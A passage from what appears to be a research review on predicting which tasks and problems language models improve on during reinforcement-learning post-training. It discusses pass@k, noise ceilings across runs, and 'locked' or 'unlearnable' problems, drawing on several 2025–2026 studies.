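where e is about 2.718. This guarantees good coverage when the KL divergence is small, but says little about long answers, whose total divergence may be large. In their experiments on an artificial graph-reasoning task, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to answer length while coverage did not change with it. During training, the KL divergence kept improving even when coverage got worse. The two measures were about equally good at predicting pass@N for small N, and coverage was better for large N.

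Their main theorem is that next-token prediction improves coverage with more data, with no explicit dependence on answer length. The intuition is that a few gaps can make the loss arbitrarily large. If a model has never seen a kind of text that makes up 0.1% of the data and gives it a probability of zero, its KL divergence is infinite, but it has lost coverage of only that 0.1%. The theorem assumes that some model in the class being trained could match the data exactly. Applying it to a later task also requires assuming that the pre-training data contain good answers to that task. The coverage profile is usually impossible to measure, because nobody knows the true probabilities of texts in the data. For tasks with a verifier, pass@k at large k is a practical substitute.

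### Changing the starting rate on purpose

Models that start with higher pass rates usually differ in other ways, such as size or training data. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, therefore changed the starting rate themselves. Their main task was to produce one exact line from a film. For each of four models, they fine-tuned one version to produce the line more often and another to avoid it, and left a third unmodified. All versions then had reinforcement learning with a *sparse* reward, which is zero unless the complete line appears. They measured these rates, in percent, from 10,000 samples before and after training:

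| Model | Raised start | Unmodified start | Suppressed start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

These results are good evidence that the starting success rate matters. The largest model learned nothing when it started at zero, while the smallest reached 92.5% after fine-tuning had raised its starting rate to 8%, so model size alone can't explain the results. The same contrast also appears within single models. However, fine-tuning on film lines may have changed more than the probability of one of those lines.

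The unmodified Qwen2-7B, which started at 3.52%, made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned the line almost perfectly. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.48% and rose about twentyfold, to 10%. Clay and colleagues describe this as complete failure, but it looks more like slow learning. In the simplified growth calculation above, a 40-step plateau for a model starting at 3.52% would correspond to about 290 steps for one starting at 0.48%, so a longer run might have succeeded. The two models are also hard to compare because they differ in size and family.

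The second task was one problem from AIME 2025. It asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, and the answer is 117. Clay and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and took 128 samples before and after training:

| Starting version | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
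| Suppressed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the sparse reward, the unmodified model went from 5 correct answers in 128 to 13, and chance alone could produce a difference almost that large. A starting rate of 3.9% was too low for rapid learning here, although 3.5% was enough for the film line. One likely reason is that every success on the film line contains the same words, so each update reinforces the last. Correct solutions to the AIME problem can use different methods and may include errors.

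A *dense* reward gives partial credit. For the film line, Clay and colleagues used

r = max(0, 1 − D/n)

where D is the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the target and n is the length of the longer text. For the AIME problem, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution for five steps that they had chosen in advance, and later steps earned more. Wrong answers can then receive different rewards, so a group with no correct answer can still provide a signal. The dense reward raised the final rate of the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B on the film line from 10.0% to 48.8%, and that of the unmodified model on the AIME problem from 10.2% to 92.2%.

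Clay and colleagues conclude that dense rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produces. This holds for starting rates of around 0.5%, but every version that started at zero stayed at zero, even with dense rewards. On the AIME problem, however, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6. Their scheme gives 0.6 for completing all five steps without reaching 117, or for answering 118, which results from counting one pair twice. The model may have relearned nearly the whole solution while still avoiding 117, the number that fine-tuning had suppressed.

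Clay and colleagues trained and tested on a single line and a single problem, so a model could do well by memorising a sentence or a number. They also used their knowledge of how to solve the AIME problem to write its dense reward, which developers could not easily do for thousands of problems. The experiments show that the starting success rate can determine whether training works, but they don't provide a threshold for other tasks.

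In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested whether training carries over to new problems. Each problem applies a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string, such as moving the first digit to the end. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised practice, which produced 18 starting checkpoints. Qu sampled each checkpoint 64 times on each of 150 test problems, then gave every checkpoint the same GRPO training on other problems of the same kind.

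All nine checkpoints that had solved at least one test problem improved. Of the nine that had solved none, eight stayed at zero. Predicting improvement for every checkpoint with any success therefore gave nine hits, no false alarms and one miss. The miss was a Gemma model whose average pass rate rose from zero to 47.6%. Qu looked at its training problems afterwards and found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its overall success rate was about 0.005%. At that rate, the 9,600 test samples would contain no success about 64% of the time, so more samples might have revealed one. This case also shows that a handful of solvable problems can be enough for a model to start learning a whole task.

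### From one checkpoint to the next

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a Harvard University study, tested reinforcement learning at different stages of pre-training, using ordinary mathematics benchmarks. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, saving checkpoints along the way. They applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, directly to each checkpoint until its results stopped improving. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K's grade-school problems on the first attempt, and GRPO raised this to about 18%.

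Pass@k before and after reinforcement learning tended to rise together on both GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. The general pattern also held on MATH for two more models. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same data started and ended higher than the smaller one, but it didn't gain more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to the training data of a 1-billion-parameter model produced much larger gains.

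Results for the earliest checkpoints also depended on the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds produced large improvements and others almost none. In one pair of runs from the same checkpoint, the training rewards were nearly identical, but one run did much better on GSM8K while the other's pass@32 fell. Because both runs began from the same weights, measuring the starting checkpoint could not have predicted this difference. The published comparison uses the favourable seeds, so it shows what reinforcement learning can achieve from a checkpoint, which is more than a single run should be expected to achieve.

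The effect of reinforcement learning on pass@k also depended on whether supervised fine-tuning came first. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on the same problems, pass@1 rose while pass@32 fell slightly, a pattern often called *sharpening*. Without the fine-tuning, both rose, which the researchers call *expansion*. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to these problems, leaving reinforcement learning to refine them.

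Training can expand the set of problems a model solves within 32 samples just by making solutions it could already sample more likely. If training raises a problem's pass rate from 0.5% to 10%, its pass@32 rises from 15% to 97%. A forecast that treats pass@32 before reinforcement learning as the ceiling may be nearly right for a fine-tuned checkpoint but far too low for an untuned one.

### Testing fine-tuned models many times

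Developers often fine-tune a model in several ways and choose the most accurate version for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy is a good guide by starting reinforcement learning from different fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct. In one set of comparisons, the versions differed in the number of training examples and how many times training repeated them. In another, they differed in which examples the researchers selected, such as the shortest or longest solutions.

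All versions then had GRPO training with 16 answers per problem. Kang and colleagues compared the final pass@1, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, with three measurements taken before reinforcement learning. These were pass@1, pass@64 estimated from 256 samples, and the loss on held-out fine-tuning examples. The figures are rank correlations between the final accuracy predicted from each measurement and the actual one:

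| What differed between versions | Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 | not comparable |
| | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 | not comparable |

Pass@64 ranked the versions better in all four comparisons. Held-out loss did almost as well when the examples came from the same source, but it can't be used to compare models fine-tuned on different kinds of text. Loss predicted Mistral's actual scores better than pass@64 did. When a line was fitted to half the versions and tested on the rest, loss explained 79% of the variation, pass@64 57% and pass@1 29%, but these figures are very uncertain because each half had only five versions.

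Pass@1 was a poorer guide because repeated fine-tuning can raise accuracy while leaving less room for later improvement. On MATH-500, one Llama version trained on varied examples was 5 points less accurate than another trained repeatedly on fewer examples before reinforcement learning, but about 6 points more accurate afterward. Kang and colleagues suggest that too much fine-tuning limits the exploration that reinforcement learning needs. A model that consistently solves easy problems but no longer solves hard ones even occasionally would have a high pass@1 and a low pass@64.

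The evidence has several weaknesses. The Llama comparisons involved only 16 or 17 fine-tuned versions, and the first Mistral comparison involved ten. Kang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each version and reported the best result, which hides differences between runs. They also left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the correlations. Most of its versions reached similar final scores despite very different accuracies before reinforcement learning, so a high starting accuracy did not predict a better final result.

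### From final accuracy to gain

Both *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* and Kang and colleagues compare one accuracy with another, and two accuracies can be highly correlated even when gains are unpredictable. Suppose starting accuracies vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and training adds a random gain, independent of starting accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between starting and final accuracy would be 0.89.

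In Qu's published results, among the nine checkpoints that solved at least one test problem before training, starting pass@64 has a rank correlation of 0.98 with final pass@1 but only 0.10 with the gain in pass@1. Part of the reason is that models that start near the top have little room to improve. One Gemma checkpoint started at 96% and gained 3 points, while a Qwen checkpoint started at 19% and gained 68.

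The comparison by Kang and colleagues is stronger evidence about gains because they also tested starting pass@1. If two models start with the same pass@1, any difference in their final pass@1 is a difference in gain. In all four comparisons, pass@64 correlated more strongly with final accuracy than starting pass@1 did, so it must have held some information about how much each version would improve that starting pass@1 did not. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* has no comparable test, and its finding that the larger model did not gain more is evidence against using base accuracy alone to predict gains.

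These correlations are between averages for whole models, so they can't show which problems a model will improve on. Duan tests that by following individual problems. The correlations also mix models that start near zero with models that already do well, while a forecast of emergence concerns only models near zero, which have plenty of room to improve. In Qu's data, six of the nine checkpoints started with a pass@1 below 20%, and among these the rank correlation with the gain is 0.89 for pass@64 and 0.77 for pass@1. Six checkpoints trained on an artificial task are too few to show that repeated sampling is the better predictor, but those with lower starting rates did tend to gain less.

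## Which problems improve after training

Duan kept the base model fixed and followed individual problems through many training runs. A single run can't show why a predictor failed. If a run improves problems that the predictor ranked low, the predictor may be poor, or the run's data and randomness may have made the outcome unpredictable. With several runs from the same base model, a researcher can measure how much the runs agree and judge the predictor against that agreement.

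### Eighteen runs from two base models

The base models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill), with eight post-training runs, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Qwen-Math), with ten. Sixteen of the eighteen runs were public checkpoints that various groups had trained with reinforcement learning. Duan trained the other two by *on-policy distillation*, in which a model writes its own answers and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. The stronger model was JustRL, another run in the collection. Related runs may agree just because they are related, so Duan also analysed a smaller set of independent runs, five for R1-Distill and eight for Qwen-Math.

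The problems came from mathematics competitions and benchmarks. Duan removed every problem whose text matched a problem in any of six public training sets, which left 1,264. Adding 268 problems from 2025 and 2026 competitions brought the total to 1,532. The base models answered most problems 256 times (R1-Distill answered one batch only 64 times), and each trained model answered each problem 64 times.

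The main analysis covers *rarely solved* problems, which the base model answered correctly at least once but at most 25 times in 256 (just under 10%). R1-Distill had 156 of these. Qwen-Math had 395, but Duan excluded 146 on which more than a quarter of its answers contained no final result, because training can raise those scores just by teaching the model to finish. On the remaining 249, the ten runs raised the average pass rate by 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, so the average problem was still far from solved after training.

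### The noise ceiling

Duan treats each run's gain on a problem as the sum of a part that all runs share and a part specific to that run. A measurement taken before training can at best predict the shared part. The *noise ceiling* is the highest correlation that any such measurement can be expected to reach with the runs' average gain. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the runs into two equal halves and average the gains on each problem within each half.
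2. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of averages. Repeat this for every possible division and take the mean, r.
3. Use the Spearman-Brown formula, R = 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the reliability of the average over all the runs, which is steadier than an average over half of them.
4. Take the square root of R.

R estimates how strongly the average gains would correlate with those from an equal number of new runs. Run-specific noise in both averages would weaken that correlation. A perfect predictor would have no such noise, so only the noise in the measured gains would weaken its correlation with them, and the ceiling is √R instead of R.

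For example, if the two halves correlate at 0.68, R is 1.36/1.68 = 0.81 and the ceiling is 0.90. A signal that correlates with the average gain at 0.45 then captures 0.45²/0.81 = 25% of the *explainable variance*, the variation a perfect predictor could account for.

The ceiling for independent runs was 0.89 for R1-Distill and 0.90 for Qwen-Math. Different groups using different algorithms had therefore improved their models on largely the same problems. The ceiling stayed between 0.83 and 0.91 when any one family of related runs was left out. It was also 0.89 for both models on the 2025 and 2026 competition problems alone, which makes it unlikely that the runs agreed only because they had all trained on the same problems.

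These ceilings apply to an average over several runs, and a single run is harder to predict. Pairs of runs from different families had a median correlation of 0.50 for R1-Distill and 0.33 for Qwen-Math. By the same square-root rule, even a perfect prediction of the shared part would correlate with one run's gains at only about 0.71 for R1-Distill and 0.57 for Qwen-Math. These lower limits apply to a developer who plans to train a model once.

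The shared part of the gain depends on the base model as well as the problem. On 152 problems that both models solved sometimes but no more than half the time, the two models' average gains correlated at only 0.25, although runs from the same base model agreed closely. A problem's content barely helped predict its gain. Duan had a language model label each problem by topic, number of steps, need for a key insight and several other features, and together the labels captured 2% of the explainable variance on R1-Distill. Similarity to known training problems correlated at 0.04 with the gain.

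### What measurements before training predict

Duan compared the base pass rate with several measurements of *likelihood*, the probability that the base model gives to a correct solution it did not write. The solutions came from a larger model of the same family, with 7 billion parameters, which found at least one for 127 of R1-Distill's rarely solved problems and 191 of Qwen-Math's. The larger model's own pass rate served as another signal. These are rank correlations with the average gain:

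| Signal | R1-Distill | Qwen-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Base pass rate | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Average log-probability per token of the solution | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Log-probability of the whole solution | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Log-probability of its least likely token | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Number of tokens outside the base model's 16 likeliest | −0.51 | −0.10 |
| Length of the solution | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.52 | 0.45 |
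| All signals combined (linear model) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Noise ceiling on these problems | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The best signals captured 30% of the explainable variance in gains for R1-Distill and 24% for Qwen-Math. By the same formula, the base model's pass rate under repeated sampling captured only about 4% and 10% alone. The larger model's pass rate predicted gains better, perhaps because it shows whether models of that family can solve the problem at all. Combining the signals did not improve the predictions, so they probably carry much the same information. A signal that works for one base model may fail for another, as the count of unlikely tokens did.

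This test put the base pass rate at a disadvantage because all the problems had pass rates between about 0.4% and 10%, and a narrow range makes any correlation smaller. Sampling noise weakens it further. If the true rates were spread evenly over that range, measuring them with 256 samples would lower the correlation by about 10%, and measuring them with 64 would lower it by about 30%. More than half of R1-Distill's rarely solved problems came from the batch with 64 samples. But noise of this size can't explain why a signal that could have reached a correlation of 0.95 reached only 0.19.

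Duan also left out problems with no correct sample. The result therefore concerns the order of problems that the base model solves occasionally. It doesn't conflict with the experiments by Clay and colleagues and by Qu, in which the largest difference was between some initial success and none.

### Final accuracy, gain and the shared baseline

The same signals captured 54% and 58% of the explainable variance in final accuracy, which, unlike gain, includes what the base model could already do. Duan's results for all eight R1-Distill runs show how the base pass rate relates to each outcome:

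| Base pass rate | Problems | Correlation with final accuracy | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 25/256 | 156 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 25/256 to 50% | 192 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 50% to just under 100% | 543 | 0.90 | −0.79 |

In the top band, the correlation with gain is strongly negative because little room for improvement remains.

The two outcomes still differ among rarely solved problems because starting rates vary by up to 10 points and many gains are smaller than that.

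Unlike final accuracy, gains also share a measurement error across runs, because every run's gain subtracts the same estimate of the base pass rate. Suppose the true rate on a problem is 5%, but the base model gets lucky and solves it in 8% of its samples. All the runs then appear to gain 3 points less than they did, and this shared error, rather than training, makes them seem to agree. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.4 points with 256 samples and 2.7 points with 64, which is substantial when average gains are only a few points.

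This shared error raises the noise ceiling. It also lowers the correlation between base pass rate and gain, because a lucky estimate raises the measured pass rate and lowers the measured gain. The true correlations are therefore probably somewhat above 0.19 and 0.29. When Duan used separate base samples for the two halves of the runs, the ceiling fell to 0.80 for R1-Distill and 0.84 for Qwen-Math, so most of the agreement between runs was real.

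### Predicting one run from another

If runs from the same base model improve the same problems, an existing run should help predict a new one. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from three sources. One was a single checkpoint from another family. Another was the best signal from the base model, chosen on the remaining runs so that the held-out run could not influence the choice. The last was the pass rate of the larger model. The table gives the average correlations, first with one shared estimate of the base pass rate and then with separate estimates:

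| Predictor | R1-Distill, shared | R1-Distill, separate | Qwen-Math, shared | Qwen-Math, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint from another family | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Best base-model signal | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Larger model's pass rate | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

With the shared estimate, the checkpoint beat the best base-model signal on 17 of the 18 held-out runs and the larger model on 16. With separate estimates, it still had an advantage, but a smaller one. For R1-Distill, averaging more runs raised the correlation from 0.54 with one other run to 0.62 with two and 0.67 with seven, although some of these runs were related to the one being predicted.

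Duan recommends sampling the base model and one existing trained version of it a few dozen times per problem, then ranking the problems by that version's gain. The method needs no reference solutions or larger model. But it can't be used on a newly pre-trained model, which has no trained version yet. Using a trained version of a different base model would probably work poorly, because the two models' gains have a correlation of 0.25.

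Both models have only 1.5 billion parameters, and all the problems are mathematical. The results might differ for larger models or for tasks such as programming, where unit tests check the solution instead of a comparison with a single final answer.

### Equal starting rates, different results

Problems with the same base pass rate can have very different pass rates after training, which limits how well the base rate predicts improvement. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared such problems in a set of 1,060 competition problems, drawing 128 answers to each from R1-Distill and from trained versions of it. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL, one of the trained versions, solved the first in 105 of 128 attempts and the second in none.

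Luck in sampling can't explain this difference. When Yang divided ProRL's answers into two halves of 64, the first problem had 53 successes in one half and 52 in the other, while the second had none in either. This pair is an extreme example, but many other problems also departed from the pattern expected if the final pass rate depended only on the starting rate. In that case, about 5% of problems should fall outside the 95% range for sampling noise around a fitted curve, but for ProRL, 38% did. Yang repeated a formal version of this test on 20 datasets, including code problems and models from other families, and every time rejected the hypothesis that a single curve fits all the problems.

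Yang therefore describes reinforcement learning as a *Markov kernel*, which assigns each starting rate p a distribution of final rates q. Knowing p is not enough to predict where in that distribution a given problem will fall.

The distribution of wrong answers may be one reason. In an idealised version of training, the final probability of each answer is proportional to

p(y)^α × e^(r/λ)

where p(y) is the base model's probability of the answer y, r is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, λ sets the strength of the reward, and α above 1 sharpens the distribution, as in power sampling. Take two problems that each have one correct answer with a probability of 10%. On the first, the other 90% is spread over 90 wrong answers of 1% each. On the second, it belongs to a single wrong answer. Let α be 2 and let the reward multiply the weight of a correct answer by 10. The correct answer then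 has a weight of 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 on both problems. The wrong answers have a total weight of 90 × 0.01² = 0.009 on the first and 0.9² = 0.81 on the second. The final pass rates are 92% and 11%. Without sharpening (α = 1), both problems would end at 53%.

Yang's data fit this explanation. For both ProRL and DeepScaleR, another trained version of R1-Distill, 33 of the 1,060 problems were *locked*: the base model had solved them at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never did. Over 99% of the trained models' answers to these problems finished normally with a boxed result, so length limits and formatting do not explain these failures. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the responses, compared with 32% on unlocked problems of similar difficulty. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. A forecaster who has already drawn the samples can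 measure how concentrated the wrong answers are with almost no extra work, so this would be a natural signal to test alongside the pass rate.

Some problems may be locked by chance. A problem with a constant pass rate of 1 in 128 has a 37% chance of no success in another 128 attempts. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, 59% had no success after DeepScaleR's training and 44% after ProRL's, so chance alone might explain up to about ten of each model's locked problems. Others were harder to recover. In an earlier evaluation of ProRL with a shorter length limit, 22 problems were locked, and 13 of them still had no success after 4,352 attempts each. Yang also gave ProRL the beginnings of the base model's correct solutions to nine persistently locked problems. ProRL never succeeded when given the first 128 tokens, and it succeeded in only 17% of attempts when given 4,096.

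A forecaster who expects every occasional success to become more frequent will wrongly predict improvement on locked problems. These problems also explain why a trained model can beat its base model at one attempt but fall behind it at many. ProRL led R1-Distill by 11.4 percentage points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.1 at k = 128. Two trained models with 7 billion parameters showed no reliable loss at large k. In a controlled comparison on 3,000 problems, Yang trained Qwen-Math with GRPO in four ways, and each version fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, the GRPO versions had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while a version fine-tuned on written solutions stayed ahead and had solved 24 more. The kind of training therefore partly determines whether an occasional success survives.

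### The dispute over unlearnable problems

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, make a stronger claim about training problems. They call a problem *hard* if the model initially solves it in less than 10% of attempts. A hard problem is *unlearnable* if the model produces at least one rewarded answer during training but still solves it in less than 10% of 32 attempts at the end. They trained three models three times each and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs agreed. The figures are percentages of the hard problems, and the last column is the remainder:

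| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No reward in at least one run | Result varied between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 | 21.9 |

The models learned only 46% to 59% of the hard problems that earned them rewards and had the same result every time, so occasionally producing a correct answer did not guarantee learning.

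Chen, He and Zhao tested whether these problems failed to improve because they supplied too few correct answers. They made every group of eight answers contain exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier ones where necessary. Learnable problems then improved more slowly, but the gap between them and the unlearnable ones remained. Groups of 64 answers did not close it, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions from another source. Relaxing two standard limits on how much training can change a model also made no difference. They also had GPT-5 write similar problems and easier subproblems. The model being trained learned many of the subproblems well, but this helped little with the original problems.

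Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model represents these unlearnable problems badly. Their main evidence comes from *gradients*, the directions in which an update would change the model's weights. The gradients from correct answers to these problems had little in common with those from other problems, so training on other problems would not help with these. The correct answers also tended to have worse reasoning, as judged by GPT-5-mini, so many of them may have been lucky. In one example, the model found the right volume of a solid, 32, by multiplying the area of the wrong square by one-eighth.

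The definition of unlearnable also uses final accuracy instead of gain, so a problem can improve tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, and still count as unlearnable. A problem that starts at 9% is not classified as unlearnable if it gains just over one point.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems and found that the unlearnable ones do improve. The average reward on these problems, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, a little over a third of the 0.112 rise for learnable problems. The rise for easy problems was 0.380.

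The set of unlearnable problems was much less stable than this difference in speed. Chakma and colleagues began with 292 hard problems and applied the published rule across five training runs, excluding any problem that earned no reward in at least one run. That left 74 unlearnable problems. When they excluded only problems that earned no reward in any run, 228 remained. Under the published rule, the set shrinks as runs are added because each run can exclude more problems. Of the 218 problems the published rule excluded, the model solved 116 at least once in a later set of 128 attempts.

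Much of the instability comes from sampling. Chakma and colleagues measured it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. For example, two sets of 150 problems that share 120 have an index of 120/180, or 0.67. When the researchers labelled problems twice using the same model, with 32 new samples each time, the index was 0.80. Between separately trained models it was 0.75. Resampling one model therefore produced about four-fifths as much disagreement (0.20) as comparing separately trained models (0.25).

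They then estimated how many samples a stable set of hard problems would need, with a pass rate of 10% as the cut-off:

| Samples per problem | Expected agreement (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| About 40 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 |
| 2,111 | 0.95 |

The last two rows are projections beyond the 128 samples used for the estimate. Chakma and colleagues also predicted the results for 40 and 64 samples before measuring them, and both measurements fell within the predicted intervals.

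With eight samples, even a problem with a true pass rate of 20% is labelled hard 17% of the time. The number of samples needed depends on how many problems lie near the cut-off, so 242 is not a general rule. Using all the samples for one estimate works better than combining several yes-or-no labels. With 128 samples, a single estimate gave an index of 0.88, while requiring four blocks of 32 to agree gave 0.79.

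The evidence from gradients weakened but did not disappear when Chakma and colleagues used the same number of correct answers for every problem. In the original comparison, gradients within the easy group were 2.3 times as similar as those within the unlearnable group, but hard problems had fewer correct answers from which to estimate each gradient. With equal numbers, the ratio was 1.5. This second comparison could include only 28 of 71 unlearnable problems, because the others had too few correct answers.

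Fewer useful updates do not fully explain the slow learning either. Unlearnable problems contributed to an average of 2.1 updates per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable ones. But 22% of the problems in this analysis improved slowly even though they contributed to at least as many updates as the average learnable problem.

The two studies agree that some problems improve slowly during training even though the model sometimes answers them correctly. They disagree about whether those problems are impossible to learn and whether the published procedure can identify them. The follow-up used a shorter length limit in training (1,024 tokens instead of 5,120), so the exact rates of improvement may not carry over. Chen, He and Zhao also found that accuracy on some of the problems they call unlearnable rose sharply with longer training, but accuracy on other problems then fell, which suggests memorisation.

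### Learning from a short trial run

*Beyond Solvability* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures how a problem responds to training by briefly training a model on it. The paper distinguishes *solvability*, the current pass rate, from *learnability*, the expected improvement for a given model, algorithm, reward and training budget.

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes and sorted the problems by how their rewards changed, into categories such as steadily rising, flat and declining. To test whether these patterns repeat, they trained the model again on two smaller sets that shared 256 problems. They measured agreement on the shared problems with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.78 for six categories and 0.88 for a division into learnable and not learnable. Like Duan's noise ceiling, this suggests that much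 of the response to training is predictable in principle.

Their method, TrajVal, estimates the response without training on the whole collection. The developer trains the base model on a random sample of the problems (512 of about 17,400 in the mathematics experiment), then tests both the base model and the briefly trained model on all of them. Each problem receives the score

s = (1 − b) × max(0, a − b)

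where b is the pass rate before the trial run and a the pass rate after it. A rise from 10% to 30% scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while a rise from 80% to 100% scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 because the problem has no room left to improve.

The trial run revealed differences between problems with the same starting rate. Zhou and colleagues took the mathematics problems with starting rates below one-third and split them in half by their gain in the trial run. The two halves had nearly identical average starting rates, 0.15% and 0.16%, but average gains of 1.4 and 10.8 points. Training on the less responsive half gave a peak average accuracy of 33.8% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.4% for the more responsive half. Averaged over the whole training run, the difference was much smaller, at 33.8% against 35.5%.

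This test measures which problems are useful to train on, which is not quite the same as which ones the model will learn to solve. The full TrajVal score also had only a modest advantage over simpler methods. Its peak accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 40.8% when using only the starting pass rate and 39.7% when choosing problems at random. But it reached the random method's peak after 66% of the training steps, while the random method took 86%. These results are averages over two runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

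A trial run resembles Duan's use of an existing checkpoint, since both use a trained model to predict the results of training. A trial run can be used on a new base model, but it takes more compute than sampling alone, and the forecast no longer comes from the untrained model.

### Whole tasks that start at chance

These studies follow single problems, many from benchmarks on which the models already do well. A direct test of the forecast would need a set of different tasks that are all at chance level, a correction for guessing, and predictions fixed before training. No published test of repeated sampling appears to meet all these conditions.

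Qu comes closest in design, proposing a protocol that requires a forecaster to classify each task before seeing any results from training. The forecaster samples complete solutions, checks some of the correct ones for valid reasoning, and tests the component skills separately. This could distinguish tasks where the model has the skills but can't yet combine them from tasks where it lacks them. But Qu's experiments compare checkpoints on one family of artificial problems, so they can't show whether the protocol picks out the right tasks from a varied pool.

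*Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares measurements on ten base models with the scores of their post-trained versions as coding agents, and reports a rank correlation of up to 0.96 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It ranks whole models by final score, and those scores were already public. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses forecasts registered in advance. It predicts when models in five Pythia series will begin to copy repeated random sequences. Its warning sign is the activity of certain attention heads, the components that use information from earlier text, rather than a count of correct samples. That sign came before the ability in every series, but the registered prediction of how early it would come was wrong.

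Whole tasks could be easier to predict than single problems. Much of the variation in Duan's gains was specific to one run, and averaging over a task's problems would partly cancel this variation if it is independent from problem to problem. It would not cancel if the training data chosen for a run helped or harmed all the problems in a task together.

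## Problems the base model never solved in sampling

A rule that flags the problems a base model solved at least once also predicts that the trained model will not solve the others. This *zero-count forecast* is wrong whenever the trained model solves one of them. In published results, the share of wrong forecasts ranges from zero to about half. It depends on the number of base-model samples, the kind of training, and above all what counts as solving a problem.

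Most studies count a problem as solved if the trained model answers it correctly at least once in many attempts, often 256. A single lucky answer can therefore reclassify an unsolved problem as solved, even though a user who asks only once would notice no difference. A stricter definition requires a pass rate high enough to make a noticeable difference on a single attempt.

### Base models that catch up

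The best-known evidence for the zero-count forecast comes from Yue and colleagues. They sampled Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, along with versions of them that other groups had trained with RLVR. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. The same pattern appeared in programming and visual mathematics, where the starting models had already had instruction tuning or distillation.

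These totals don't give an error rate for the forecast, but Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved in two cases. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23, so the forecast was right for all seven problems that the base model had failed. In a stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. Across both cases, about one in 34 forecasts was wrong, or 3%. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as 15%.

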